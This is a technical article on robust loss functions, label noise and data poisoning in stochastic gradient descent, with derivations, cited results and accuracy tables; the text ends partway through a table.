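# Robust loss functions for noisy and poisoned labels, and the role of strong convexity in stochastic gradient descent

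## How a wrong label moves a model trained by stochastic gradient descent

A robust loss function is a measure of prediction error whose shape limits how much one wrongly labelled example can change a model during training. The whole training objective is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed quadratic, which limits how far the best-fitting parameters can shift when part of the data changes. Both matter for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure used in most modern machine learning, which adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch.

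Labels go wrong for ordinary reasons. Han, Tsang and Chen (2016), in *On the Convergence of A Family of Robust Losses*, mention crowdworkers who label bird pictures without enough training, and recommender systems that count every click, even an accidental one, as a sign of liking. Wrong labels are common even in datasets that researchers have relied on for a decade. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a standard document-classification dataset, 320,000 of them training data, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, put the share of wrong labels at about 12% for the validation images of ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark.

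### The update and the slope of the loss

Supervised training starts from n examples, each an input x with a label y. The aim is to find the parameter vector w that makes the average loss as low as possible:

F(w) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(w),

where Fᵢ(w) measures how badly a model with parameters w fits example i. Computing the gradient of F takes a pass over all n examples. SGD avoids that cost by drawing one example at random and stepping against the gradient of that example's loss alone:

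w ← w − α ∇Fᵢ(w).

The step size α is a small positive number. The average step over all possible draws equals a step along the full gradient. The formula includes no check on the label, so a mislabelled example has the same weight, 1/n, as any other. Each time SGD draws it, the parameters move towards fitting the wrong label.

How far they move is easiest to read off in a two-class problem with a linear model. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the model's score for an input be f(x) = w·x, with the sign of the score as the prediction. The margin z = y f(x) is positive when prediction and label agree and negative when they disagree. Most two-class losses depend on an example only through its margin, so Fᵢ(w) = ℓ(z) for some curve ℓ. The chain rule then turns the update into

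w ← w − α ℓ′(z) y x.

The label and the input determine the line along which the parameters move, and the slope ℓ′(z) and the length of the input determine how strongly the example moves them. Wherever the loss slopes downwards, one step raises the example's own margin from z to z + α|ℓ′(z)|‖x‖². In a neural network, the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters replaces x, but the factor ℓ′(z) remains, so the choice of loss matters there too.

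### One mislabelled point under four losses

Suppose a point's true class is +1 and, partway through training, the model scores it at +4, a confident and correct prediction. An annotator has labeled it −1, so the margin is −4. The table below shows the effect of a single SGD step on this point, with an input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the pull on the same point when the model's score, and therefore the margin, is 0.

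| Loss | Formula | Pull at margin −4 | Score after one step from +4 | Pull at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 10 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.98 | 3.90 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 3.90 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.018 | 3.998 | 0.25 |

Under squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the disagreement, so the better the model has learned the true class, the harder a wrong label pulls it back. At margin −40 the pull would be 82. Under logistic and hinge loss, the pull levels off at 1. Under sigmoid loss, it peaks at margin 0 and fades as the margin becomes more negative. At −4 it is more than 500 times weaker than under squared loss. Han and colleagues make the same comparison with the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss cut off at a fixed ceiling. Beyond the cut-off its slope is exactly zero, so a mislabelled point there contributes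 nothing to the update.

With a convex loss, an example's pull on the model cannot fade as the example is fitted worse. The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, so a convex loss that slopes downwards at margin 0 must slope downwards at least as steeply at −4. A convex loss can at most cap the pull, as the hinge does. Losses whose pull does fade are non-convex, and training on them can end at different parameter values depending on where it starts.

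If training starts from w = 0, every example has margin 0, so the column for margin 0 gives the slope for right and wrong labels alike. For each of the four losses, the average first step is therefore α|ℓ′(0)| times the mean of yx over the recorded labels. If chance flips each label independently with probability η, the expected value of a recorded label is (1 − 2η) times the true one, so the expected first step keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, to 60% of its length at η = 0.2. Wrong labels acquire large negative margins only after the model has learned from the correct majority, and a loss whose slope fades at such margins gives no protection until then.

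The drawback is that the slope depends only on the margin, and a rare but correctly labelled example can also have a margin of −4. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set. Among the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, which leaves a fairly small group of plain, correctly labelled images. These proportions favour a loss that discounts large disagreements, but it would also discount the 39% without a wrong label. Guo tested trained classifiers on images outside their training data, so the proportions may differ for margins during training.

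### Lipschitz, smooth and strongly convex

Optimisation theory has standard terms for limits on slope and curvature, and Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect the definitions. A function is Lipschitz with constant G if its value never changes by more than G per unit of distance:

|F(u) − F(v)| ≤ G‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

For a differentiable function this amounts to saying that the gradient is never longer than G. A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient, in turn, changes at a bounded rate, so that the function has no kinks:

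‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

And a differentiable function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if it rises above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a quadratic:

F(v) ≥ F(u) + ∇F(u)·(v − u) + (μ/2)‖v − u‖² for all u and v.

Such a function has exactly one minimiser, written w* below.

As functions of the margin, the four losses differ in smoothness, convexity and Lipschitz continuity. The hinge loss is Lipschitz with constant 1 but not smooth, because it has a kink at margin 1. The logistic loss is Lipschitz, smooth and convex, but not strongly convex, because its curvature approaches zero at large positive and negative margins. The squared loss is smooth and strongly convex but not Lipschitz. The sigmoid loss is Lipschitz and smooth but not convex.

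Moving from the margin to the parameters changes the constants. If the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, a single example's gradient never exceeds X, the length of the largest input, so the bound on the gradient depends on the bound on the inputs. Curvature changes more, because the squared loss of one example is flat in every direction perpendicular to its input. Garrigos and Gower note that a least-squares objective is strongly convex only when no direction is flat for every example.

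The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large parameters. Adding it to any convex loss makes the sum strongly convex with constant at least λ. If the loss is non-convex, such as the sigmoid, the sum is strongly convex only if λ is large enough to outweigh the loss's downward curvature.

### Why strong convexity and a slope limit collide

A function that is strongly convex over the whole parameter space cannot also be Lipschitz there. To see this, write the strong-convexity inequality once from u to v and once from v to u, and add the two. The function values cancel, leaving

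(∇F(u) − ∇F(v))·(u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖².

Now let u be any point w and let v be the minimiser w*, where the gradient is zero. Since a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, it follows that

‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖.

The gradient of a strongly convex objective grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimiser, so no fixed G can bound it. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the belief in such a bound a common misconception. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption*, trace this belief to the classical analysis of SGD, which assumed bounded gradients even for strongly convex objectives.

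SGD can reach the distant regions where the gradients are large. Nguyen and colleagues show this with the average of the two functions w²/2 and w, which is strongly convex. Starting from w = 0, SGD draws the second function t times in a row with probability 1/2ᵗ, and each draw moves w further in the negative direction. Under the usual schedules the step sizes add up to infinity, so there is a small probability that w moves beyond any given distance from 0. The gradient of the first function grows with that distance, so it can become arbitrarily large.

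For the training of a regularised linear model the conflict is less damaging than it looks, because the two parts of the gradient have different sources. For a single example the gradient is ℓ′(z) y x + λw. The label appears only in the first term, whose length a Lipschitz loss caps at X if its slope is at most 1. The unbounded growth comes from λw, which has no label in it and draws the parameters back towards zero. The update becomes

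w ← (1 − αλ)w − α ℓ′(z) y x.

If training starts at zero and αλ is at most 1, the parameters never leave the ball of radius X/λ. From a point on its edge, the first term shortens w by αX, and the second can add back at most αX. Inside the ball, the full gradient has length at most 2X, so the objective has both bounded slope and strong convexity wherever training takes the parameters. X and λ also bound how far wrong labels can shift the parameters. Garrigos and Gower instead assume bounded gradients only inside a ball known to contain the minimiser, and move the parameters back into that ball whenever a step leaves it.

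### From chance errors to chosen ones

The damage from a given share of wrong labels depends heavily on how they became wrong. In the simplest model, symmetric noise with k classes and noise rate η, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and otherwise changes to one of the k − 1 wrong classes, each equally likely (*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, 2026). With ten classes and η = 0.4, each wrong class receives about 4.4% of the labels. The cleanest theoretical guarantees are for symmetric noise and losses whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant.

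Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends on the true class. An annotator may often mistake one breed of dog for another but rarely mistake a dog for a lorry. In the document collection that Larson and Leach audited, error rates range from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so a single symmetric rate cannot describe them. For two classes, the noise has two parameters, the probability ρ₊ that a true +1 becomes −1 and the probability ρ₋ that a true −1 becomes +1.

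Instance-dependent noise lets the rates vary with the input as well as the class, so a blurred photograph can be more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one of the same class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case, and requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input x so that the recorded label still carries information about the true one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that simpler models give every example of a class the same chance of error, however hard it is to label.

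In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts part of the training data to change the trained model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways an outsider can do this. They can leave corrupted data on the web for automated tools to collect, send it to a service that learns from its users, or take part in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data.

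*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker alters. Label-flipping attacks change only chosen labels, clean-label attacks change only the inputs, and the most flexible attacks change both or add invented examples. Attackers also differ in whether they want the model to fail broadly, to misclassify one particular input, or, in a backdoor attack, to learn a pattern that triggers a chosen response when it appears later.

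Random label flips at rate η shorten the expected first SGD step from w = 0 but don't change its direction. An attacker who flips a fraction ε of the labels can change the step's direction by picking examples whose inputs point the same way, which shifts the mean of yx by up to 2εX along those inputs' shared direction. Later in training, an attacker facing the sigmoid loss would benefit from choosing points near margin 0, where the loss is steepest.

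If the attacker also writes the inputs, the cap X holds only if the person training the model enforces it, and the attack can work without any wrong labels. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker added many words from legitimate email to messages labelled as spam. The filter then gave legitimate email higher spam scores.

### Three meanings of robustness

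Claims that a method is robust to bad labels can refer to three quantities. The first is parameter shift, the distance between the parameters learned from corrupted data and those learned from clean data. The second is accuracy on clean test data. The third is excess risk, the learned model's expected loss on clean data minus the lowest attainable expected loss.

The size of a parameter shift does not determine its effect on accuracy. If corruption doubles every entry of w, the shift is as large as w itself, but every score keeps its sign and no prediction changes. In a model with one parameter, a move from 0.01 to −0.01 is a shift of only 0.02 but reverses every prediction.

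Excess risk is more closely tied to the parameters. If the expected loss is Lipschitz with constant G, moving the parameters a distance δ changes it by at most Gδ. Bounding the distance from the excess risk requires strong convexity, which gives (μ/2)‖w − w*‖² ≤ excess risk, where w* is now the minimiser of the expected loss. An excess risk of 0.01 then places the parameters within about 0.45 of w* when μ = 0.1, but only within about 4.5 when μ = 0.001. Likewise, the SGD convergence theorems that Garrigos and Gower list for strongly convex objectives mostly bound the squared distance to the minimiser, while those for merely convex objectives bound the excess objective.

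Zhao and colleagues note that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without losing much performance on benign ones, so a targeted attack can succeed while test accuracy barely changes. Excess risk, like test accuracy, is an average over inputs, so it may not reveal such an attack either. A small parameter shift does give a guarantee for each input, at least in a linear model. A shift of length δ changes the score of any input of length at most X by at most δX, so a prediction can flip only if its original score was within δX of zero.

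## Losses whose minimiser survives random label noise

In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) call a loss noise-tolerant if the model that minimises the expected loss, or risk, on noisy labels has the same accuracy on clean data as the model that minimises it on clean labels. Both models are chosen from the same family, such as all linear classifiers. They compare the models' predictions rather than their parameters because a large change in parameters can leave every prediction unchanged.

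### The condition for two classes

Flipping a label turns the margin z into −z. If each flip happens with probability η whatever the input, an example with clean margin z has the expected loss

(1 − η) ℓ(z) + η ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2η) ℓ(z) + η [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

The bracket adds up the loss over both possible labels, so it does not depend on which label is right. Suppose it equals the same constant K at every z. Averaging over the data then gives

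R_η(f) = (1 − 2η) R(f) + ηK,

where R(f) is the risk of model f on clean labels and R_η(f) its risk on noisy ones. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved this result. When η is below 1/2 the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so the noisy risk ranks all models in the same order as the clean risk and has the same minimiser. The result holds for any distribution of inputs and any family of models, and the person training the model need not know η. At η = 0.2 the differences in risk between models shrink to 60% of their clean size. Above 1/2 the factor is negative and the order reverses.

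A loss that meets the condition is called symmetric. The table gives ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) at an undecided score and at a confident one.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 4 | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 if z < 0, ½ if z = 0, 0 if z > 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ramp | hinge, cut off at 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 5 | No |
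| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.39 | 4.04 | No |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 2 | 54.6 | No |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2 | 34 | No |

The 0–1 loss counts errors. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SGD cannot use it, but the sigmoid and ramp losses approximate it with usable slopes. The ramp loss meets the theorem's condition only if its ceiling is exactly 2. With a ceiling of 1, the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) falls from 2 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1, even though the slope still drops to zero for badly fitted examples, so that drop is not enough for the theorem to apply. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) presents evidence that some non-convex losses proposed for noisy labels are not noise-tolerant with linear models.

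For the losses that fail, the bracket grows with the size of the score, so noise adds a penalty on confidence. For a single input whose true class is certain, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score rises if labels are clean, but at η = 0.2 the best score is log 4, about 1.39. That score still has the right sign. Noise can cause errors only when one set of parameters has to produce suitable scores for many inputs.

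The only convex losses that satisfy the condition ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) are straight lines. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be linear. Up to scale and shift, that leaves the unhinged loss.

### More than two classes

With k classes, write L(f(x), j) for the loss when the label is j, and suppose these k values add up to a constant C whatever the model predicts. Under symmetric noise an example with true class y has the expected loss

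(1 − η) L(f(x), y) + (η/(k − 1)) [C − L(f(x), y)],

and averaging over the data gives

R_η(f) = (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) R(f) + ηC/(k − 1).

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) derives this formula and shows from it that the minimiser stays the same as long as η < (k − 1)/k. At this threshold, the correct class is exactly as common among the labels as each wrong one, so the labels carry no information. With ten classes, the threshold is 90%, and the factor in front of R(f) is 0.56 at η = 0.4 and 0.11 at η = 0.8.

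Classification networks usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is log(1/p_y) for label y. Its sum over all k labels has no upper limit, because a single probability near zero makes it arbitrarily large. The mean absolute error is 2 − 2p_y, and its sum is always 2k − 2, so it is symmetric, but networks trained with it often fit the data slowly. The sum of the squared error between the probabilities and the label varies between k − 1 and 2k − 2, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bounded range makes it more robust than cross-entropy.

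Another drawback of mean absolute error is that minimising it makes a model overconfident where classes overlap. If the true class probabilities at an input are q₁, …, q_k and the model predicts p₁, …, p_k, the expected loss there is 2 − 2Σ qⱼpⱼ, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely class.

Losses that recover probabilities are not robust in this way. A loss is strictly proper if the true probability is the only estimate that minimises its expected value, as with the logarithmic loss. Symmetric noise changes a true probability p of class +1 to η + (1 − 2η)p, and a strictly proper loss recovers this noisy probability instead of p. At η = 0.2, a true probability of 95% becomes 77%. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, conclude that strictly proper losses are not robust to any amount of class noise. This includes non-convex losses, so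 abandoning convexity does not by itself make a loss robust. However, their result concerns probability estimates. The predicted class in this example does not change, because 77% is still above one half.

### Squared loss passes without being symmetric

For the squared loss the sum over both labels is 2 + 2z², which is far from constant, and the pull of a mislabelled example grows without limit. Manwani and Sastry nevertheless proved that it is noise-tolerant for linear classifiers under symmetric noise. For a score s = w·x,

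(s − y)² = s² − 2ys + 1,

and the label appears only in the middle term. Random flips multiply the expected value of that term by 1 − 2η and leave the rest alone. If no direction in parameter space is flat, the objective is strongly convex in w, and its only minimiser is

w* = (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ E[yx] on clean labels, and (1 − 2η) w* on noisy ones.

Every score shrinks by the same factor and none changes sign. At η = 0.3 the parameter vector is 60% shorter, but the predictions are unchanged. Label noise still leaves predictions unchanged when a regulariser is added, because the regulariser changes only the matrix E[xxᵀ], which contains no labels.

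A loss is noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy labels gives the same accuracy as minimising it on clean labels, even if another loss gives higher accuracy. Manwani and Sastry trained linear classifiers on flower measurements from the Iris dataset to separate one species from two others, using ten random noisy versions at each noise rate. At η = 0.3, accuracy fell from 92.7% without noise to 90.1% for least squares, from 98.7% to 90.1% for logistic regression, and from 98.7% to 83.7% for a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. Least squares lost the least accuracy of the three but started lower, so it ended level with logistic regression. A search method that minimises the 0–1 loss without gradients fell from 97.5% to 97.1%.

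The same paper shows how the other convex losses fail. In its example, two points of class −1 lie at x = 5 and x = 10, one point of class +1 lies at x = 11, and the classifier is sign(x + b). Under logistic loss, the best b on clean labels is −10.51, which puts the boundary between 10 and 11. With 30% random label flips, the best b becomes −9.86, and the point at 10 is misclassified. The exponential loss moves the boundary further, to 8.31.

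### Four points that defeat convex potentials

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that such failures can be as bad as guessing. They studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones, usually by lowering a loss one weight at a time. Their theorem covers every convex potential, meaning a convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous slope that is negative at margin 0, and approaches zero as the margin grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, but the hinge loss does not because its slope is discontinuous.

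The dataset has four points in the plane, all of class +1, with γ a small positive number:

- one point at (1, 0), which has a large margin;
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ).

The classifier w = (1, 0) classifies all four examples correctly. For every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ for which the minimiser of the noisy risk misclassifies both penalizers, so its error rate is one half.

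For example, at η = 0.2 the expected logistic loss at each point is lowest when the score is about 1.39. A first weight of 1.39 gives the point (1, 0) that score, but with γ = 0.02 it gives the other three points scores of only about 0.03. Raising those three scores to 1.39 through the first weight alone would require a weight near 70, and the flipped copies of (1, 0) would then incur a very large loss. Raising the second weight doesn't change the score of (1, 0). Each unit adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts γ from the score of each of the two penalizers, so at first the total loss falls. The minimum is at w of about (1.5, 6.8), where the penalizers score −0.11.

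Long and Servedio also showed that neither stopping early nor a preset limit on the sum of the absolute weights helps. They tested a larger version with 21 binary features and 4,000 examples per dataset, in which a plain majority vote of the features gives every example its true class. With 10% random label flips, the convex boosters AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost had average training errors of 33%, 30% and 27% over 100 datasets.

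The squared loss is not a convex potential, because it rises again beyond margin 1, and it remains noise-tolerant on the four points. With γ = 0.02, however, its minimiser on clean labels is about (1.05, 5.44), which misclassifies both penalizers. Its error rate is therefore one half with or without label noise.

### The unhinged loss as a way out

Van Rooyen and colleagues looked for a convex loss that avoids this theorem and proposed the unhinged loss, 1 − z. The theorem does not apply because this loss has no lower bound. A mislabelled point with a large negative margin adds a large loss, but a correctly labelled point with a large positive margin adds a large negative one. The losses at margins z and −z always sum to 2, as the symmetry condition requires.

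The unhinged loss has a slope of −1 everywhere, so the influence of a mislabelled example never decreases. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe this as a second way to tolerate label noise. In their account, the sigmoid and ramp losses reduce the influence of badly fitted examples, whereas the unhinged loss maintains the influence of well-fitted ones, which are more likely to have correct labels.

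With a constant slope, every SGD step for a linear model behaves like the first step from w = 0, which random flips shorten on average but do not turn. Since nothing stops w from growing, training needs a limit on its length or a regulariser. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² the minimiser is

w = (1/λ) E[yx].

With strong enough regularisation, the hinge loss has the same minimiser as the unhinged loss, and therefore the same noise tolerance. If λ is at least X², where X is the largest input length, every score at the unhinged minimiser w lies between −1 and 1, where the two losses are identical. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this equivalence for the support vector machine, and show that as the regularisation grows, the minimisers of other smooth convex potentials approach the same solution.

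That solution can be a poor classifier. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with another small dataset of class +1 only. A quarter of the probability is on (1, 0), a quarter on (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half on (γ, −2γ). A linear classifier can separate the data, but for any γ below 0.09 the average of yx gives the third point a negative score, so minimising the unhinged loss gives an error rate of one half on clean labels. Increasing a point's margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the point is already classified correctly, so two distant points outweigh a nearby one with twice the probability of either. On natural data the loss has given reasonable accuracy, which Long and Servedio link to its close relation to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often works well.

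### How much of the blame belongs to the linear model

The squared and unhinged losses are counterexamples to the claim that any method based on a convex surrogate loss is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". Many later authors read the 2010 theorem as a result about convexity itself, and *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including this claim.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the model class, linear separators, rather than from the losses or the algorithms. A richer class helps because noise moves each class probability towards one half but never across it, as the calculation for strictly proper losses shows. A model that can choose its score separately at every input will predict the same class with or without noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues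 prove this for every classification-calibrated loss, that is, every loss whose unrestricted minimiser is also optimal for the 0–1 loss. These losses include all convex potentials. Under the logistic loss, such a model would give each of the four points a score of 1.39 and make no errors.

Long and Servedio had said much the same in their original paper. Their construction forces a linear model to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas a model without that restriction could give all errors equally small losses. The disagreement is over the lesson people took from the theorem, not the theorem itself, and Mansour and colleagues have the better case that the failure needs both a convex potential and a restrictive model. However, non-convex losses are harder to minimise, and richer models need more data.

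### Error rates that depend on the class or the input

If the noise rate varies with the input, the factor can no longer come out of the average. For a symmetric two-class loss,

R_η(f) = E[(1 − 2η(x)) ℓ(y f(x))] + a constant.

When noise rates differ between inputs, training gives more weight to those with reliable labels and may misclassify the others. In an example by Manwani and Sastry, 16 points have a curved true boundary, and the best straight line gets two of them wrong. One of those two has a noise rate of 12.5%, and three other points have a rate of 40%. Under the noisy 0–1 risk, an error on the more reliable point has weight 0.75, while an error on any of the other three has weight 0.2. A line with four errors therefore has a lower noisy risk than the line with two.

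The reweighting does not change the minimiser if some model in the family has a clean risk of exactly zero. That model's loss is zero at every input, so no choice of positive weights can make another model better. In 2014, Ghosh and colleagues gave this as the extra condition for instance-dependent noise, together with η(x) < 1/2 everywhere. If the lowest clean risk is r > 0, the noisy minimiser has a clean risk of at most r/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. For η_max = 0.4, this bound is 5r.

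The sigmoid loss is never exactly zero, so it cannot meet the condition directly. Ghosh and colleagues use a steeper version, 1/(1 + e^(βz)). If some model in the family separates the clean classes perfectly, a large enough β restores noise tolerance. But a large β makes training with SGD harder. The slope's magnitude is β/4 at margin 0, but at β = 5 it is only about 10⁻⁸ at margin −4, so SGD can hardly correct a point that starts out badly wrong.

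Even when the classes are separable, label noise that varies between points can move the minimiser of the squared loss. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points around a circle, with the upper half in one class and the lower half in the other. They gave 12 of the points a noise rate of 40% and the other 24 no noise. The least-squares boundary tilted by about 19 degrees and put four points on the wrong side.

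Class-conditional noise in two classes has a simple remedy if the two rates are known. With rates ρ₊ and ρ₋, a symmetric loss effectively weights the true classes by 1 − 2ρ₊ and 1 − 2ρ₋. Ghosh and colleagues proved in the 2014 paper that multiplying the loss on every recorded −1 by

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₋ + ρ₊)

makes the two weights equal and restores the clean minimiser, provided that ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 the multiplier is two thirds, which offsets the surplus of false −1 labels. The clean risk need not be zero.

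For k classes and unknown noise rates, the result in the 2017 paper has more conditions. The loss must lie between 0 and C/(k − 1), as the mean absolute error does. The lowest clean risk must be zero, and within each true class the right label must be more common than any wrong one. The last condition is mild, and even the letters in the collection that Larson and Leach audited, with 31.3% wrong labels, would meet it. A clean risk of zero is much harder to reach. Ghosh and colleagues call that condition restrictive, though symmetric losses worked well without it in their experiments.

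### Splitting any loss into two parts

Lemire Paquin and colleagues turn the symmetry condition into a recipe. From any k-class loss, subtract its average over all k labels:

L_sym(f(x), y) = L(f(x), y) − (1/k) Σⱼ L(f(x), j).

Subtracting a loss's mean over the labels leaves a part that sums to zero over the labels and is therefore symmetric. The paper proves that this split into a symmetric part and a label-independent part is unique, up to a constant moved between the two. Symmetric noise multiplies the symmetric part by 1 − ηk/(k − 1) and leaves the label-independent part unchanged, so it changes the minimiser only by giving the label-independent part more relative weight.

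For cross-entropy, with sⱼ the score of class j before the softmax, the loss is −s_y + log Σⱼ e^(sⱼ). The logarithm does not involve the label, and what remains is

−s_y + (1/k) Σⱼ sⱼ,

a k-class version of the unhinged loss. Under mild conditions, chiefly that the loss treats all classes alike, it is the only convex symmetric loss with k classes. Applied to the squared error on softmax probabilities, the recipe gives the mean absolute error. The two-class logistic loss splits into −z/2 and a label-independent remainder, which is why it can be approximately robust when the parameters are small.

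The paper then combines the k-class unhinged loss with the mean absolute error to form α-MAE, where α sets the share of the mean absolute error. The unhinged part has no lower limit, so the researchers rescale each vector of scores to length 1. The table gives mean test accuracy over three runs, in per cent, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In the last column, the wrong labels tend to come from classes similar to the true one.

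| Training loss | Clean labels | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| k-class unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 |

The two new losses are far more accurate than cross-entropy under symmetric noise, but about three points less accurate on clean labels. Their advantage disappears under heavy class-conditional noise, where the theorem needs its extra conditions. On a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, α-MAE reached 59.4%, against 56.4% for the best earlier loss in the comparison. Mean absolute error is also symmetric, but it fails in every column, including the one without noise.

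### What the theorem takes for granted

The derivation assumes that labels flip at a rate independent of the input. Real annotators violate this assumption to varying degrees, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates it completely.

It also treats the risk as an average over unlimited data. A real training set records one label per example, and a wrong label stays wrong however often SGD draws that example. The 2014 proof covers only the expected risk, and the paper gives only a plausibility argument for finite samples. The 2017 paper adds a bound for model families of finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family can produce. For the 0–1 loss, if sampling error lowers accuracy on the noisy distribution by at most ε, it lowers accuracy on clean data by at most ε/(1 − ηk/(k − 1)). With ten classes and η = 0.8, that is 9ε. Sampling error typically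 falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the factor of 9 takes about 81 times as much data.

This bound is not very informative about a network large enough to fit any labelling of its training set. Such a network minimises the mean absolute error on the recorded labels by reproducing every wrong label, exactly as with cross-entropy. If training with a symmetric loss still resists the noise, this is because SGD has not reached that minimum, and the theorem applies only to minimisers.

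The step-size schedule can matter as much as the loss. For the table above, Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the step size along a cosine curve. They also trained with a constant step size that they cut to a tenth after 95% of the training. With this second schedule, the unhinged loss's result at 80% symmetric noise rose from 21.0% to 37.1%. At 40% class-conditional noise, its result rose from 42.6% to 64.8%, while cross-entropy's rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%, so the unhinged loss went from below cross-entropy to above it.

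## Robust losses for deep networks

For a network that can memorise its training set, the path SGD takes towards the minimum of the loss matters more than the minimum itself, which the symmetry theorem describes. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, and a loss whose gradient shrinks on badly fitted examples can prolong the stage at which the network has learned mostly from correct labels. The drawback is that the network fits every example badly at the start of training, so correct labels also produce small gradients.

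### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after adding 40% symmetric noise to the labels. With cross-entropy, the average probability the network gave the wrong labels stayed low at first, then grew quickly once the network began to overfit. Researchers call the first stage early learning and the second memorisation.

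Deep networks fit correct labels before random wrong ones, probably because correctly labeled images of the same class move the parameters in similar directions. Images of cats, for example, share features, so their steps add up. Images labeled "cat" by chance have little in common, so their steps partly cancel. The network can fit these labels only through details of each image, which takes longer. An attacker can reverse this order by flipping labels on images that resemble one another.

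Once the network has fitted most correct labels, the wrong ones dominate the gradient. With softmax outputs and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of an example's recorded label has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, and p has reached 0.95 on the correct labels but only 0.005 on the wrong ones. The correct labels then contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the average magnitude, and the wrong ones contribute 0.4 × 0.995 = 0.398, or 93% of the total.

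### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's remedy was a family of losses between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error:

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss approaches cross-entropy, log(1/p). At q = 1 it is 1 − p, half the mean absolute error. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so the pull on the label's score is p^q(1 − p). In the example above, q = 0.7 cuts the wrong labels' share of the total pull from 93% to 25%, and q = 1 cuts it to 7%.

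| Probability p of the recorded label | Typical situation | Share of cross-entropy's pull at q = 0.7 | Share at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Start of training, 1,000 classes | 0.8% | 0.1% |
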